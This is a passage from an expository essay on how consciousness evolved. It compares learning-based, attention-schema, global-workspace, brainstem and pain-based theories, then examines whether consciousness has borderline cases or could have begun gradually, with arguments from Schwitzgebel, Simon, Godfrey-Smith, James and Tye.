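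Birch and colleagues propose a list of eight capacities for consciousness, and a bird needs all of them to learn about wasps. It must share information between its senses and other systems, and combine a wasp's stripes and buzz into one object. It must pick the wasp out from the background, represent it, and retain information about it over time. It needs a way of evaluating what happened and a body it can control. It must also distinguish the effects of its own movements from events in the world, or it could mistake an approaching wasp for one it is moving towards.

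Birch and colleagues think that researchers with very different theories could agree that an animal with all eight capacities is conscious. Even a panpsychist could accept this, while thinking that far less would be enough. The claim concerns living organisms under the actual laws of nature, so an imaginary zombie with the same capacities is not a counterexample. Nor, they argue, is an AI system that learns in this way, which they compare to a virus. Viruses have open-ended heredity only because living hosts exist, and the machine could learn this way only because conscious animals had built it.

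From existing studies, Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates are capable of unlimited associative learning, as are octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. They think sea slugs, earthworms and their relatives, and roundworms probably are not, though biologists have studied too few of these species to be sure. According to their theory, an animal capable of unlimited associative learning is conscious, but an animal without this ability may be conscious too.

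The evidence that any animal has the full set of learning abilities is incomplete, even for familiar species. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish can learn about new combinations, learn across a gap in time and form chains of associations, but experimenters studied these abilities separately. In 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no direct test of all three together. Honeybees can learn about new visual combinations and form chains of associations between smells. Learning across a gap is harder to show in bees, because a smell may linger after the experimenter removes its source. Bees might also use separate mechanisms to learn about sights and smells, neither of them open-ended.

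If these conjectures are right, consciousness probably evolved at least three times, in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. The first vertebrates, which lived in the Cambrian period more than 500 million years ago, would already have been conscious. Many new animal forms appeared fairly quickly in that period, and Ginsburg and Jablonka think learning helped to cause this. In their view, animals that could learn found new food and new places to live within a single lifetime. They also became better predators, which put pressure on their prey to get better at escaping. Birch and colleagues note that this hypothesis about learning's role in the Cambrian could be false even if the marker is a good one.

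The role of experience in this account is less clear. The marker would be equally reliable whether experience made the eight capacities work or was a necessary by-product of them. More fundamentally, Mikhalevich sees little reason to trust this kind of learning as a marker of consciousness without a theory of what produces consciousness.

Ginsburg and Jablonka think that feelings affect behaviour. In *The Transition to Experiencing* (2007), they described the simplest feelings as states that motivate an animal from its own point of view, and linked them to associative learning. In *Consciousness*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) argued that consciousness produced a new category of selection, which they call mental selection, where animals make choices based on patterns that they consciously perceive and have feelings about. For example, if birds learn to dislike striped insects, more striped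 insects survive, and the birds' preferences shape the insects' evolution. But stripes would spread in the same way if the birds recognised and avoided the insects unconsciously. The example shows how much perception and learning can change the course of evolution, but leaves open whether they had to involve experience.

### A model of attention

In Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, picking out one object from the background is only one of eight capacities. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano centres his account on attention. *From Sponge to Human* (Graziano and Webb, 2017) defines attention at its simplest as strengthening some signals over others, so that a nervous system devotes its limited resources to what matters.

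Sponges have no nervous system. The hydra, a small relative of the jellyfish, has a nerve net that responds in the same general way wherever something stimulates it. The first useful step beyond this is competition between signals, in which neighbouring cells inhibit one another. Suppose a row of light-sensitive cells faces a scene that is bright on the left and dark on the right. The cells on the left receive 10 units of light and those on the right receive 4, and each cell subtracts a fifth of the total that its two neighbours receive. Cells well inside the bright area then send a signal of 6, and those well inside the dark area send 2.4. But at the border, the last cell on the bright side sends 7.2 and the first cell on the dark side sends only 1.2. This larger difference makes it easier for the animal to see where an object ends.

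Arthropods and vertebrates both have this kind of competition. Their ancestors may have separated as early as 650 million years ago, so Graziano and Webb suggest that it evolved even earlier.

The next step is central control. The optic tectum, a structure in the midbrain, combines information from several senses and turns the eyes, head and body towards whatever is most important. Every vertebrate examined so far has one, including lampreys, so it probably evolved early in vertebrate evolution, around 520 million years ago. To control gaze well, the tectum uses an internal model, which is information that describes the body and predicts the effects of moving it. For instance, the model predicts that the image will shift to the left when the eyes move to the right. If the image shifts in some other way, the movement has gone wrong or something outside has moved.

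The cortex added control over covert attention, which a person uses to follow one conversation in a noisy room without turning towards it. Graziano and Webb date this step to at least 300 million years ago. Covert attention can also be directed at memories and thoughts, and it helps store information for use much later.

Engineers have found that a controller works better if it contains a model of what it controls. Graziano and Webb infer that a brain that controls attention needs a model of attention, which they call an attention schema. Without one, attention would be less stable. The schema describes roughly what attention is doing and what will follow from it, but leaves out the neurons and synapses, because the brain does not need those details to control attention.

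They then imagine questioning a man who is looking at an apple. His brain contains a model of the apple, so he can say that it is red and round. It also contains a model of himself, so he can say he is a person and comes from Buffalo. When asked how he is related to the apple, he draws on his attention schema and says that he has a mental possession of the apple. He cannot name any physical properties of this possession, because the schema describes none. He concludes that it is something non-physical inside him that lets him know about things and react to them.

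On Graziano and Webb's theory, people believe that they have experience only because of a simplified model in their brains. The model does not include the information that it is a model, and this, they argue, is why people insist that they have experience and find the theory so hard to believe. They compare the belief in experience to the old belief that white light was pure brightness without any colour. Newton showed that white light is a mixture of colours.

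Part of this reasoning needs more support. A model can leave out the physical properties of attention without describing attention as non-physical, just as a road map can leave out elevation without leading drivers to believe that the country is flat. Graziano and Webb have to explain why the man mistakes a gap in his information for a fact about himself, when people do not generally do this with other things their brains represent incompletely.

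Graziano and Webb identify awareness with the attention schema, which selection favoured because it helps to control attention, so experience in this sense is an adaptation. If "experience" instead means the non-physical possession that the man describes, then on their theory it does not exist, and so it is neither an adaptation nor a by-product. This position is close to illusionism. People's belief in something non-physical might still be a by-product, since a more detailed model might have controlled attention just as well without producing the belief.

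Jerry Coyne criticised the theory in *Has the evolution of consciousness been explained?* (2016), a post on *Why Evolution Is True* about Graziano's article in *The Atlantic*. Graziano had imagined a crocodile with a speech device connected to its attention schema, which might report that it had something intangible inside it. Coyne accepted that each improvement in attention could have helped animals to reproduce, but thought that Graziano dodged the problem when he came to consciousness itself. He argued that a computer could do everything in the account without being conscious, and that self-driving cars already did much of it. Graziano had added that the schema was later adapted to track what other animals were attending to, which helps to predict their behaviour. Coyne replied that an unconscious computer could do that as well.

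Coyne's objection is strong if the theory is meant to explain experience as most people understand it. Nothing in the account of the schema implies that having one feels like anything. The objection is weaker against the theory's explanation of what people say. A computer with a suitable attention schema would also report an intangible awareness, as the theory predicts, whether or not it had any. Graziano would add that explaining the report leaves nothing further to explain, but Coyne rejects this claim.

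### Sharing information across the brain

Global workspace theory describes what happens to information after attention selects it. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed a version based on networks of neurons. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Their results compete for access to a workspace with limited capacity. The brain strengthens the winning signal and makes its content available to the other systems, which is when the content becomes conscious.

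For example, a deer drinking from a stream is processing the taste of the water, the light on the surface and the position of its legs when a twig snaps behind it. The sound outcompetes these other signals and reaches the systems for memory, vision and movement planning, so the deer can connect it with an earlier attack, search the trees and prepare an escape route. If the sound had remained within the auditory system, the deer might have twitched an ear but could not have used all these abilities together to respond to the threat.

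The theory describes how brains work now and does not include a series of evolutionary steps, an omission that Newen and Montemayor (2025) criticise in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*. However, a plausible series is not hard to construct. In an animal whose sense of smell affected only feeding and whose vision affected only escape, a new connection that allowed it to flee from the smell of a predator would have been useful straight away. Further connections would have helped for similar reasons, and a shared workspace would eventually have allowed any system to use information from any other. Birch and colleagues include a minimal workspace among their eight capacities, so their account gives this series an approximate date.

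Dehaene also says the workspace lets an animal keep information available for as long as it needs, after the original stimulus has gone. The workspace also compresses the information, for example by reducing a complicated scene to "predator on the left", and passes the result on for further processing. Newen and Montemayor agree that these abilities greatly increase what an animal can learn.

All this is useful, but Mikhalevich objects that the theory leaves open whether experience helps to unify the information or only results from its unification. She adds that broadcasting makes information accessible to other systems, which is access consciousness, but it is not clear that this also makes it phenomenally conscious. The learning account has the same problem because it relies on the workspace to explain how an animal coordinates what it perceives.

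A supporter could reply that experience is the broadcast itself, rather than its cause or effect, and so has the same benefits. But broadcasting would be equally useful if this claim were false, so its usefulness does not support the claim.

### The upper brainstem

Attention schemas and global workspaces are usually located mainly in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In 2007 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued that the core of consciousness is much older and lies in the upper brainstem, which includes the midbrain, at the base of the brain. An animal has to combine what it perceives with what it needs and what it could do next. A thirsty animal that sees water on one side and a predator on the other cannot make a good decision from its thirst, its surroundings or its possible movements alone. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* summarises Merker's proposal as one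 in which the brainstem integrated this information first, and the cortex became involved later in some groups of animals.

Part of the evidence comes from brain surgery and brain damage. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* describes the work of Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who found that patients under local anaesthetic remained conscious while surgeons removed large areas of cortex, and that even losing an entire hemisphere had limited effects on consciousness. But damage to a small part of the upper brainstem quickly ended it.

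Merker also relied on evidence from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cortex is missing from birth. Doctors often classify these children as in an unconscious vegetative state, but Merker, who spent a week with several of them in 2004, thought they were conscious. *When does consciousness arise?* cites Alan Shewmon's observations of children with the condition who recognised familiar people, reacted to pain and preferred some music to other music. Newen and Montemayor report that cats whose cortex has been removed can still move around purposefully and learn to choose the correct arm of a maze by sight.

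This evidence has two main weaknesses. First, the brainstem might keep the cortex running as a power supply keeps a computer running, in which case damage to it would end consciousness even if consciousness arose entirely in the cortex. Cottier (2026), in *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, identifies this as the main point in dispute, and most researchers still favour the power supply view. Second, the patients who lost one hemisphere still had the other, so their cases cannot show that the brainstem is enough for consciousness by itself.

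The children and the cats are better evidence on that point, but they cannot tell us what they feel. Huxley took his brain-damaged frogs as evidence that complicated behaviour can occur without consciousness, while Merker takes fairly similar behaviour as evidence that consciousness can occur without a cortex. Both inferences depend on a prior view about what such behaviour requires. The children's smiles and preferences suggest consciousness more strongly than the frogs' climbing does. However, some of the children may have a little working cortex, and a brainstem that develops without a cortex may take on tasks it would not normally perform.

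### The argument from pain

In 2026 the neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron made a more specific case for the brainstem. According to *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness* (Starr, 2026), they begin with a difference between pain and other sensations. When surgeons stimulate the visual cortex with a small electric current, patients see flashes of light, and when they stimulate the auditory cortex, patients hear sounds. But stimulating the areas of cortex that become active during pain rarely causes pain.

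Devor had been developing this argument for almost twenty years. In *Pain, cortex, and consciousness*, Devor (2007) noted that epileptic activity spreading widely through the cortex does not cause pain either, and that damage to the cortex does not abolish it. In *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, Dolan (2026) describes a patient, reported in 2015, who still felt pain despite extensive damage to the areas most researchers connect with it. If pain arose in the cortex, one would expect stimulation to produce it and damage to remove it. Devor and Baron infer that pain arises elsewhere, and they favour the brainstem. In rats, injecting a tiny amount of anaesthetic into one part of the brainstem produces a state much like general anaesthesia.

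*Direct cortical stimulation–evoked symptoms in the human temporal pole* reports an exception to the failure of stimulation to cause pain. When doctors stimulated the front tip of the temporal lobe, 13 of 50 patients felt pain, mostly in the head and face. Eight of them described something like brief electric shocks around the cheek and mouth. These shocks were on the same side as the electrode, although each half of the cortex mainly represents the opposite side of the body. The current may therefore have reached nerves of the face instead of producing pain through the cortex. If so, the exception does little to weaken Devor and Baron's argument.

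A more serious difficulty is that pain might depend on a pattern of activity across many areas of cortex. An electrode affects only a small region, and an epileptic discharge is too disorganised to reproduce a precise pattern. A widely distributed process might also continue after several of its parts are lost. This would explain why stimulation fails to produce pain and why damage does not abolish it, without locating pain in the brainstem. The experiment on rats fits the power supply view equally well.

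*Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) argues that pain was the first experience to evolve because it requires much less processing than vision. To see an object, the brain must extract complex features from what reaches the eye, and mammals use the cortex for this. Pain's basic message, to fight or flee, is available at the first connection in the central nervous system. On this account, the cortex later supplied complex information to a system that was already conscious.

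This makes an early origin of pain plausible but its function harder to explain. If the instruction to flee is available so early, a nervous system could act on it before anything felt painful, as when someone pulls their hand off a hot stove before it hurts. A defender of the account needs to identify something that pain does after the first reaction.

### Alarm, alertness and reflection

Newen and Montemayor's ALARM theory is an attempt to explain how small improvements in nervous systems could lead to consciousness. It divides the evolution of consciousness into three stages, each with its own function.

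The first stage is basic arousal, a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other simple feelings without focused attention. Animals normally keep their internal conditions stable by making gradual adjustments, such as sweating more as the temperature rises, but these are too slow if an animal suddenly enters a dangerously hot place. It needs to ignore every signal except the heat and get out. Newen and Montemayor think the first feelings served as an alarm in such emergencies, and that they depended on the upper brainstem and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

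They accept that an unconscious mechanism could set off the escape, but they think pain has further benefits. Someone with a burned hand keeps it away from the stove, and rests it while it heals because using it hurts. Pain is also a general sign of danger, so the person learns to avoid anything that causes it, including things their ancestors never encountered. One painful experience can be enough for this, whereas unconscious learning, they say, typically requires repetition.

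The second stage, general alertness, adds the ability to focus on one thing and switch to another. An animal can attend to the sound that comes before food and ignore everything else, and so learn more precise regularities. It can also overrule an alarm, as a waiter may do by holding on to a painfully hot plate because dropping it could burn a customer. If the pain becomes too strong, the waiter drops it. Newen and Montemayor think this stage requires the cortex, at least in mammals, and they reject Merker's view that consciousness never depends on the cortex.

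The third stage is reflexive consciousness, in which an animal represents its own mental states or those of others. Newen and Montemayor cite an experiment in which monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from a set of four. A correct choice earned a large reward and a wrong one earned nothing, but the monkeys could also decline the test for a small reward. They declined more often after long delays, apparently because they could tell that they had forgotten. Reflexive consciousness helps with long-term planning and managing one's reputation. For example, a person might hold the hot plate just to impress others. Newen and Montemayor do not think this stage involves a new kind of experience, only general alertness directed at minds.

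An experiment on anaesthetised macaques has been used to argue that the first two stages are distinct. Stimulating part of the thalamus woke the monkeys, and they lost consciousness again as soon as the stimulation stopped. While awake, they reacted to pain and other stimuli but could not do tasks that needed focused attention. This suggests that the first stage can occur without the second. But the monkeys still had a cortex, so the experiment does not show that the older structures can produce feelings without one.

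The evidence that pain itself has these benefits is also weaker than it looks. Newen and Montemayor point out that people who cannot feel pain rarely live long. But the nerves that detect injury often do not work in these people, so they lack the signal as well as the feeling. An unfelt signal that lasted as long as the injury could also make a person rest an injured hand and avoid the stove. Newen and Montemayor distinguish between consciousness being an adaptation and being an inseparable part of one. Their examples fit both possibilities, and the by-product view would predict the second if experience is a necessary by-product.

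### How the accounts compare

The accounts overlap more in the processes they describe than in their conclusions about which animals are conscious.

| Account | Useful steps | When experience appears | Which animals have it | What experience does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning (Birch and colleagues) | Reflexes, simple conditioning, unlimited associative learning | By the Cambrian in vertebrates | Most vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, some arthropods | The marker does not settle this; Ginsburg and Jablonka think it guides choices |
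| Attention (Graziano and Webb) | Competing signals, control by the tectum, control by the cortex | Gradually, with the human kind perhaps from 300 million years ago | Simple attention schemas in almost all animals with nervous systems; human-like awareness perhaps only in mammals, birds and reptiles | Awareness is a model that helps to control attention |
| Broadcast (Baars, Dehaene) | Specialised systems, then a shared workspace | No date of its own | Animals with a workspace | Unclear whether it unifies information or results from this |
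| Brainstem (Merker, Devor and Baron) | Integration of needs, perception and action, or pain; the cortex later | Before the cortex | Probably vertebrates in general | Helps to choose actions, or makes the animal respond to harm |
| ALARM (Newen and Montemayor) | Alarm, focused attention, reflection on minds | Early, at least in vertebrates | Basic arousal in many vertebrates; reflection in far fewer species | Has a different function at each stage |

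The accounts disagree most clearly about fish and bees. A goldfish is conscious on the learning account and probably on the brainstem account, but on Graziano's it may lack anything like human awareness. A honeybee is conscious on the learning account if it is capable of unlimited associative learning. The brainstem account provides little basis for judging bees because its evidence concerns vertebrate brains. The accounts' dates for the origin of consciousness also differ by more than 200 million years. If early vertebrates had the first experiences, then control of attention by the cortex evolved far too late to explain the origin of experience, though it may explain why people describe their experiences as they do.

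Knowing more about fossils and family trees could show when the tectum or open-ended learning evolved, but it would not settle these differences because it could not show whether either involved experience. *How to Live in the Moment* argues that researchers have to test theories about the function of consciousness mainly through experiments on humans and other living animals, because evolutionary reasoning alone cannot test them well enough.

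Fitch and colleagues give another reason to look for such a function. They argue that if experience does something that nothing else in the animal does, an animal without it would behave differently, so no creature could behave exactly like us without experience. That conclusion is too strong, because although an animal that lost only its experience would then behave differently, a creature with another mechanism in its place might not.

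None of these accounts yet shows that experience has a function of this kind. Newen and Montemayor come closest to a testable claim when they say that learning from a single event typically depends on feeling. If people could regularly learn to avoid something after one harmful event they did not consciously feel, pain would lack one of the main advantages the ALARM theory attributes to it.

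## Whether consciousness can begin gradually

Learning, attention and the sharing of information around the brain could all have improved by small steps. It is less clear that experience could have begun that way. Imagine a line containing one of a woman's ancestors from every generation, starting with a single-celled organism and ending with the woman herself. Four claims about this line seem plausible, but they cannot all be true:

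1. The single-celled organism had no experience.
2. The woman has experience.
3. Each member of the line differs only slightly from its parent, and such a slight difference never separates a creature with experience from one without any.
4. Every member of the line either definitely had some experience or definitely had none.

Suppose a line of descent begins with animals that lack experience and ends with animals that have it. If every animal in the line either definitely has experience or definitely lacks it, then at some point a parent without experience had a child with it. This is impossible if a slight difference between parent and child is never enough to start experience. Evolutionary theory supports the claim that children differ slightly from their parents, but it does not tell us whether a slight difference could be enough.

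*Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) lists four possibilities: there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures, some creatures are in between, everything is conscious, or nothing is. Schwitzgebel argues that even people who accept one of the last two views will usually have to choose between a sharp line and a grey area eventually. For example, someone who thinks the ordinary concept of consciousness is confused will probably want a better concept that applies to people and not to stones, and can then ask whether that concept has borderline cases.

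### What can come in degrees

Experience can be more or less rich, and animals can be more or less alert, but neither is the same as whether there is any experience at all. Someone watching a football match in the rain has richer experience than someone lying in a dark, silent room. Alertness means being awake and responsive, and experience can be rich without much of it, as when a person has a vivid dream.

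Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, quotes a 2016 paper in which Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen say that a mildly sedated person may be conscious of less than a fully alert person without being less conscious. They compare having a subjective point of view to being a member of the United Nations, which, unlike being healthy, does not come in degrees.

Suppose a woman reading in bed grows drowsy until she has only muddled images of the story, then falls into dreamless sleep. While drowsy, she is less alert but still having experiences, so this stage is not a borderline case of consciousness. As *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains blog, puts it, being only partially awake is definitely like something. A borderline case would have to come later, when it was neither quite true that she was having an experience nor quite true that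 she wasn't.

A worm among our ancestors could have been wide awake without having any experience, while a fish whose only experience was a vague discomfort would still have been definitely conscious. Biologists can describe many ways animals' experiences might differ, but as Godfrey-Smith notes, a critic can reply that all these animals are conscious and differ only in how rich their experience is. Such differences therefore do not show that experience began gradually.

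### The argument against borderline cases

In *Vagueness and Zombies*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. He accepts that it can be unclear whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but even in such a case there is definitely a sensation.

Michael Antony had already tried to turn this intuition into an argument. In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), he argues that our concept of a conscious state does not meet the conditions for having borderline cases. He thinks that to understand a vague word such as "bald", one must be able to imagine a series of people, from clearly not bald to clearly bald, in which something such as the amount of hair changes gradually. According to Schwitzgebel's summary, the difficulty with consciousness is finding something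 to vary. It cannot be having a point of view, because anything that has one is already conscious, and it cannot be brain structure, because the concept of consciousness does not specify which physical structures, if any, matter.

Simon thinks Antony's conditions are either too easy to meet or too strict, and offers a different argument:

1. For every borderline case of a word, some description would show a fully competent speaker why the case is borderline. "Five feet ten inches" does this for "tall" in a room of ordinary-sized European men.
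2. Zombies are conceivable, so a purely physical description of a creature never rules out that it is definitely a zombie.
3. A borderline conscious creature would not definitely be a zombie, so no purely physical description could show that a creature was borderline conscious.
4. No description that mentions experience could show this either.
5. Therefore there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

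For the fourth step, Simon examines the descriptions other philosophers have suggested. Calling a creature "borderline conscious" only asserts that it is borderline. Saying that it is on the border between feeling pain and feeling nothing raises the same problem about pain. The philosopher Michael Tye offers a more promising example, in which someone listens through headphones to fainter and fainter sounds until they cannot tell whether they have heard anything. Simon replies that the experience of sound could still stop at an exact moment, even if the listener cannot identify it. Falling asleep could also happen at an exact moment that the person cannot identify.

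Simon admits that he has no general way to rule out such descriptions. He also makes an exception for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes how matter behaves but not its intrinsic nature, and that this intrinsic nature explains consciousness. If this view is true, people may one day have concepts for describing borderline cases.

The first premise is the weakest. Suppose consciousness is a kind of broadcasting in the brain, but nobody could discover this from the meaning of the word "conscious". A creature whose brain only partly broadcast its information might then be borderline conscious, even though someone who knew only the meaning of the word could not tell this from a description of its brain. Simon supports the premise with words such as "tall" and "orange", but people can see borderline cases of these for themselves. Schwitzgebel also points out that a concept can mislead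 people about the things it applies to. In 1500, people might have thought that a continuous range of substances lay between lead and gold and that everything was either alive or not, but the truth turned out to be closer to the reverse.

The argument would have large consequences if it worked. Antony (2006) argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correct in this respect, then common versions of the familiar theories of consciousness are false, because nearly all the processes they identify with consciousness come in degrees.

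### A sharp start

Someone who accepts that consciousness has no borderline cases can say that one of the woman's ancestors was the first to be conscious. Its brain would have crossed a threshold that its parent's brain had not quite reached. Small changes sometimes have large effects. Water cools without changing much and then freezes, and a wooden beam bends a little more with each extra kilogram until it breaks.

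Schwitzgebel raises a dilemma for this view. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that it can suddenly support a coin, for example. If consciousness starts in a similar way, many features of the brain and behaviour should change together too. But he sees no evidence that this always happens. Waking up changes a great deal at once, but people also have experiences while they dream. He also finds no point in the development of a human fetus, or in a comparison of different animals, at which everything changes together. If experience can instead start when almost nothing else changes, it seems to have hardly any effects.

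Even freezing has intermediate states if one looks closely enough, so a sudden change in the brain might make borderline consciousness brief without ruling it out.

The possibility that experience has hardly any effects is less of a problem for the by-product view, since a by-product need not help an animal do anything. Selection might have favoured larger brains because they guided movement better, and experience might have started when they reached a certain size. But if there are no borderline cases of consciousness, the by-product view needs an exact threshold. Robinson and colleagues suggested a law under which any system with enough tightly connected processing units is conscious. "Enough" would have to mean an exact number, for example 100,000, so that an animal with 99,999 units would have no experience at all. The law would also have to define exactly what counts as a unit and as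 a tight connection, although real cells and connections vary continuously.

A property dualist can accept an exact law of this kind as a basic fact about nature. A physicalist would find it harder to accept, because they have to explain why experience is identical to one brain process and not to another that is almost the same. The threshold would also be difficult to find if crossing it changed almost nothing else.

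The first experience might instead have been tiny. Schwitzgebel calls this the luminous penny view, because someone with a single penny can buy hardly more than someone with nothing, but does have some money. Perhaps the first conscious animal felt only a faint urge to withdraw from something harmful. Crossing the threshold into consciousness would then make little difference to its behaviour.

Schwitzgebel doubts that any animal has only a speck of experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious, one would expect its visual experience to have some detail. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails. To find a simple enough animal, one has to consider simpler and simpler organisms, until one is close to saying that everything is conscious.

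This objection assumes that a conscious animal's experience roughly matches what its senses can do. That may be false, since people process a great deal of information unconsciously. An early fish might have used its eyes without visual experience and still have felt faint pain. This would fit the proposal that pain was the first experience to evolve. But there would still be an exact boundary between the first fish to feel this pain and its parent, which felt nothing.

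### A gradual start

Schwitzgebel himself thinks consciousness has borderline cases, as baldness does. No single hair makes the difference between bald and not bald. Similarly, on his view, some of the woman's ancestors definitely had no experience, later ones definitely did, and for those in between neither was definitely true. No generation would then be definitely the first to be conscious.

His positive argument is that almost every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees. Information can be available to more or fewer systems in the brain, and an animal's learning can be more or less flexible. If consciousness requires enough of one of these things, there is no reason to expect an exact point at which an animal has enough. This is a good argument for anyone who thinks consciousness is a brain process of this kind, but a dualist who believes in an exact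 law connecting brains with experience need not accept it.

The obvious objection to borderline consciousness is that nobody can imagine a case of it. If we try to imagine a snail's borderline experience, we imagine either a simple experience, such as a vague sense of damp, or nothing. Schwitzgebel replies that the demand to imagine a borderline case is incoherent, because imagining what a state is like requires a state that is definitely like something, and a borderline state is not definitely like anything. Someone looking through a filter that shows only definitely bald people will never see a borderline case of baldness, but they shouldn't conclude that there are none.

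He also compares the objection to a pupil's complaint about imaginary numbers. Nobody can picture 3*i* sheep, where *i* is the square root of −1, but mathematicians can use such numbers without contradiction, and physicists use them in quantum mechanics.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on Tye's 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves in a state that resembles it. If Nagel is right, a successful attempt to imagine a borderline experience would itself be only borderline conscious. We can still imagine such a case from the outside, for example by picturing a brain that only partly broadcasts a signal.

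If these replies are right, we would be unable to imagine borderline consciousness from the inside whether or not it existed, so our failure to imagine it is little evidence either way. The conclusion that borderline cases exist depends on the argument that consciousness is based on something that comes in degrees, not on these replies.

A critic might add that some definitely bald men are closer to the borderline than others, while all definitely conscious states seem equally conscious. Schwitzgebel answers that some other vague words work this way too. Cars, bicycles and buses are equally clear examples of vehicles, but a motor home without its wheels is a borderline case. He also suggests that some conscious states might be closer to the borderline than others, depending on how vivid they are or how widely the brain broadcasts them. Richness would then be relevant to whether there is experience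 at all, but only if consciousness depends on a state being vivid or widely broadcast enough.

Godfrey-Smith argues that consciousness began gradually, though not along a single scale from less to more conscious. He compares it to life, which biologists now think of as a cluster of abilities, including metabolism and reproduction. Viruses have only some of these abilities, so listing what they can do is more informative than calling them alive or not alive. He thinks the abilities that make up experience also arose separately. Even single cells can sense and respond to their surroundings. Later, nervous systems allowed animals to coordinate their whole bodies, and some animals began to distinguish the effects of their own movements from other events. He believes this gave them an increasingly definite point of view.

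If consciousness began gradually, it need not follow that bacteria are conscious. Godfrey-Smith points out that saying height comes in degrees does not mean that many more people are tall. An organism with only some of the relevant abilities might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. He also says that experience could have evolved gradually but late, for example if it depended on working memory or the cortex.

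The comparison with life is helpful but limited. We can understand what viruses lack by describing what they do. But we can describe an early animal's sensing and movement without mentioning experience, so it is hard to see why having some of these abilities would amount to having partial experience. Godfrey-Smith says his account makes the connection seem less mysterious to him, but he admits that this reaction does not count for much by itself. In *Consciousness and Evolution*, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines studying living "semi-conscious" creatures to learn how their brains work, though he wonders whether the phrase contradicts itself.

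Evolutionary by-products can develop gradually. The human chin developed as the jaw shrank, and some of our ancestors probably had a slight bump that was a borderline chin. Experience might have developed in a similar way as selection improved the brain for other reasons, so this version of the by-product view does not need an exact threshold. But nobody has an account of partly formed experience that is as clear as our idea of a partly formed chin.

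Godfrey-Smith denies that experience has a particular function. He thinks that once evolution produces something that acts as animals do, it has produced something with a point of view. Even so, experience would be a by-product only if it were something more than the abilities that selection favoured. Being alive likewise has no function separate from metabolism, reproduction and so on, and we would not usually call life a by-product of them.

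### No start at all

The remaining possibility is that the single-celled organism already had some form of experience, and so did everything before it. James sets out an argument for this view in *The Principles of Psychology*. Evolution only rearranges existing material, and the atoms in our brains once drifted in a cloud of gas. But feelings seem entirely different from moving atoms, so if they appeared at some later stage, something completely new entered the world. A theory that explains everything by continuous evolution rules this out, so consciousness must have been present from the beginning, as what James calls "mind-dust".

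James thought describing early consciousness as "nascent" did not help explain it. He compared the description to the excuse given for an illegitimate baby in the novel *Midshipman Easy*, that it was "a very small one". This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a tiny first experience would be easier to explain than a large one. It is less effective against Schwitzgebel and Godfrey-Smith, who deny that anything fundamentally new had to appear.

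Jerry Coyne criticises the argument from continuity in *Philosopher thinks panpsychism (“all matter has mind”) is probably true* (2017), a post on Why Evolution Is True. He says that if the argument works for minds, it should work for every biological property, so electrons and rocks must have a metabolism too. This shows that continuity alone is not enough to support the conclusion. But James could reply that metabolism is only a complicated rearrangement of matter, while feeling does not seem to be. James's argument therefore depends on experience not being a physical process, which physicalists reject.

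James did not accept the mind-dust theory. He thought its supporters had failed to explain how tiny bits of experience could combine into an experience like ours. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had pointed out that we hear a continuous tone when taps follow one another faster than about 16 times a second, and he inferred that many small feelings had combined into one. James replied that the combining could happen in the nerves before there was any feeling. Many impulses might produce a single slow process in the cortex, and that process might produce a single sensation. He added that if bits of experience could combine by themselves, it would be hard to see why cutting the connections between parts of the nervous system divides consciousness, since the bits on each side of the cut should still be able to combine.

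Tye also concludes that something like consciousness was there from the start, but his argument relies more on the claim that consciousness is sharp, meaning that it has no borderline cases. He had previously defended the opposite view, as Schwitzgebel notes in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye argues that borderline cases of consciousness make no sense. Every plausible physical basis for consciousness does have borderline cases, so he thinks consciousness cannot just be one of these physical processes. It might instead be something non-physical that suddenly appeared during evolution, but according to Closer to Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, he finds it hard to believe that something so new and sharp could have emerged from vague physical processes without any explanation.

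Tye's solution is that the simplest particles have a basic property he calls consciousness*, which has no content. In his view, people have experiences of particular things because their brains contain states that represent those things and are ready to guide action and reasoning. When particles form such a state, it acquires consciousness* from them. Tye compares this to a play made up of elegant acts, which may itself be elegant depending on how the acts fit together. Rocks and trees contain conscious* particles but no states of the right kind, so they are not conscious as a whole. Complex experience could therefore appear gradually even though consciousness* itself never began.

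The Notre Dame reviewer doubts that this solves the problem. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a state is ready to guide action. It should then also be vague whether the state has acquired consciousness* from its particles, unless the transfer happens at an exact point. But an exact point would be as arbitrary as the ones Tye criticises in other theories. His solution avoids the need for a first appearance of consciousness*, but it is still difficult to say when an animal became conscious.

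Other versions of the view that everything is conscious face a similar difficulty. If every particle has experience, defenders of the view must say whether every group of particles also has an experience of its own. Ten particles can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. If only some groups are conscious, defenders need a rule for deciding which ones, and that rule may have borderline cases.

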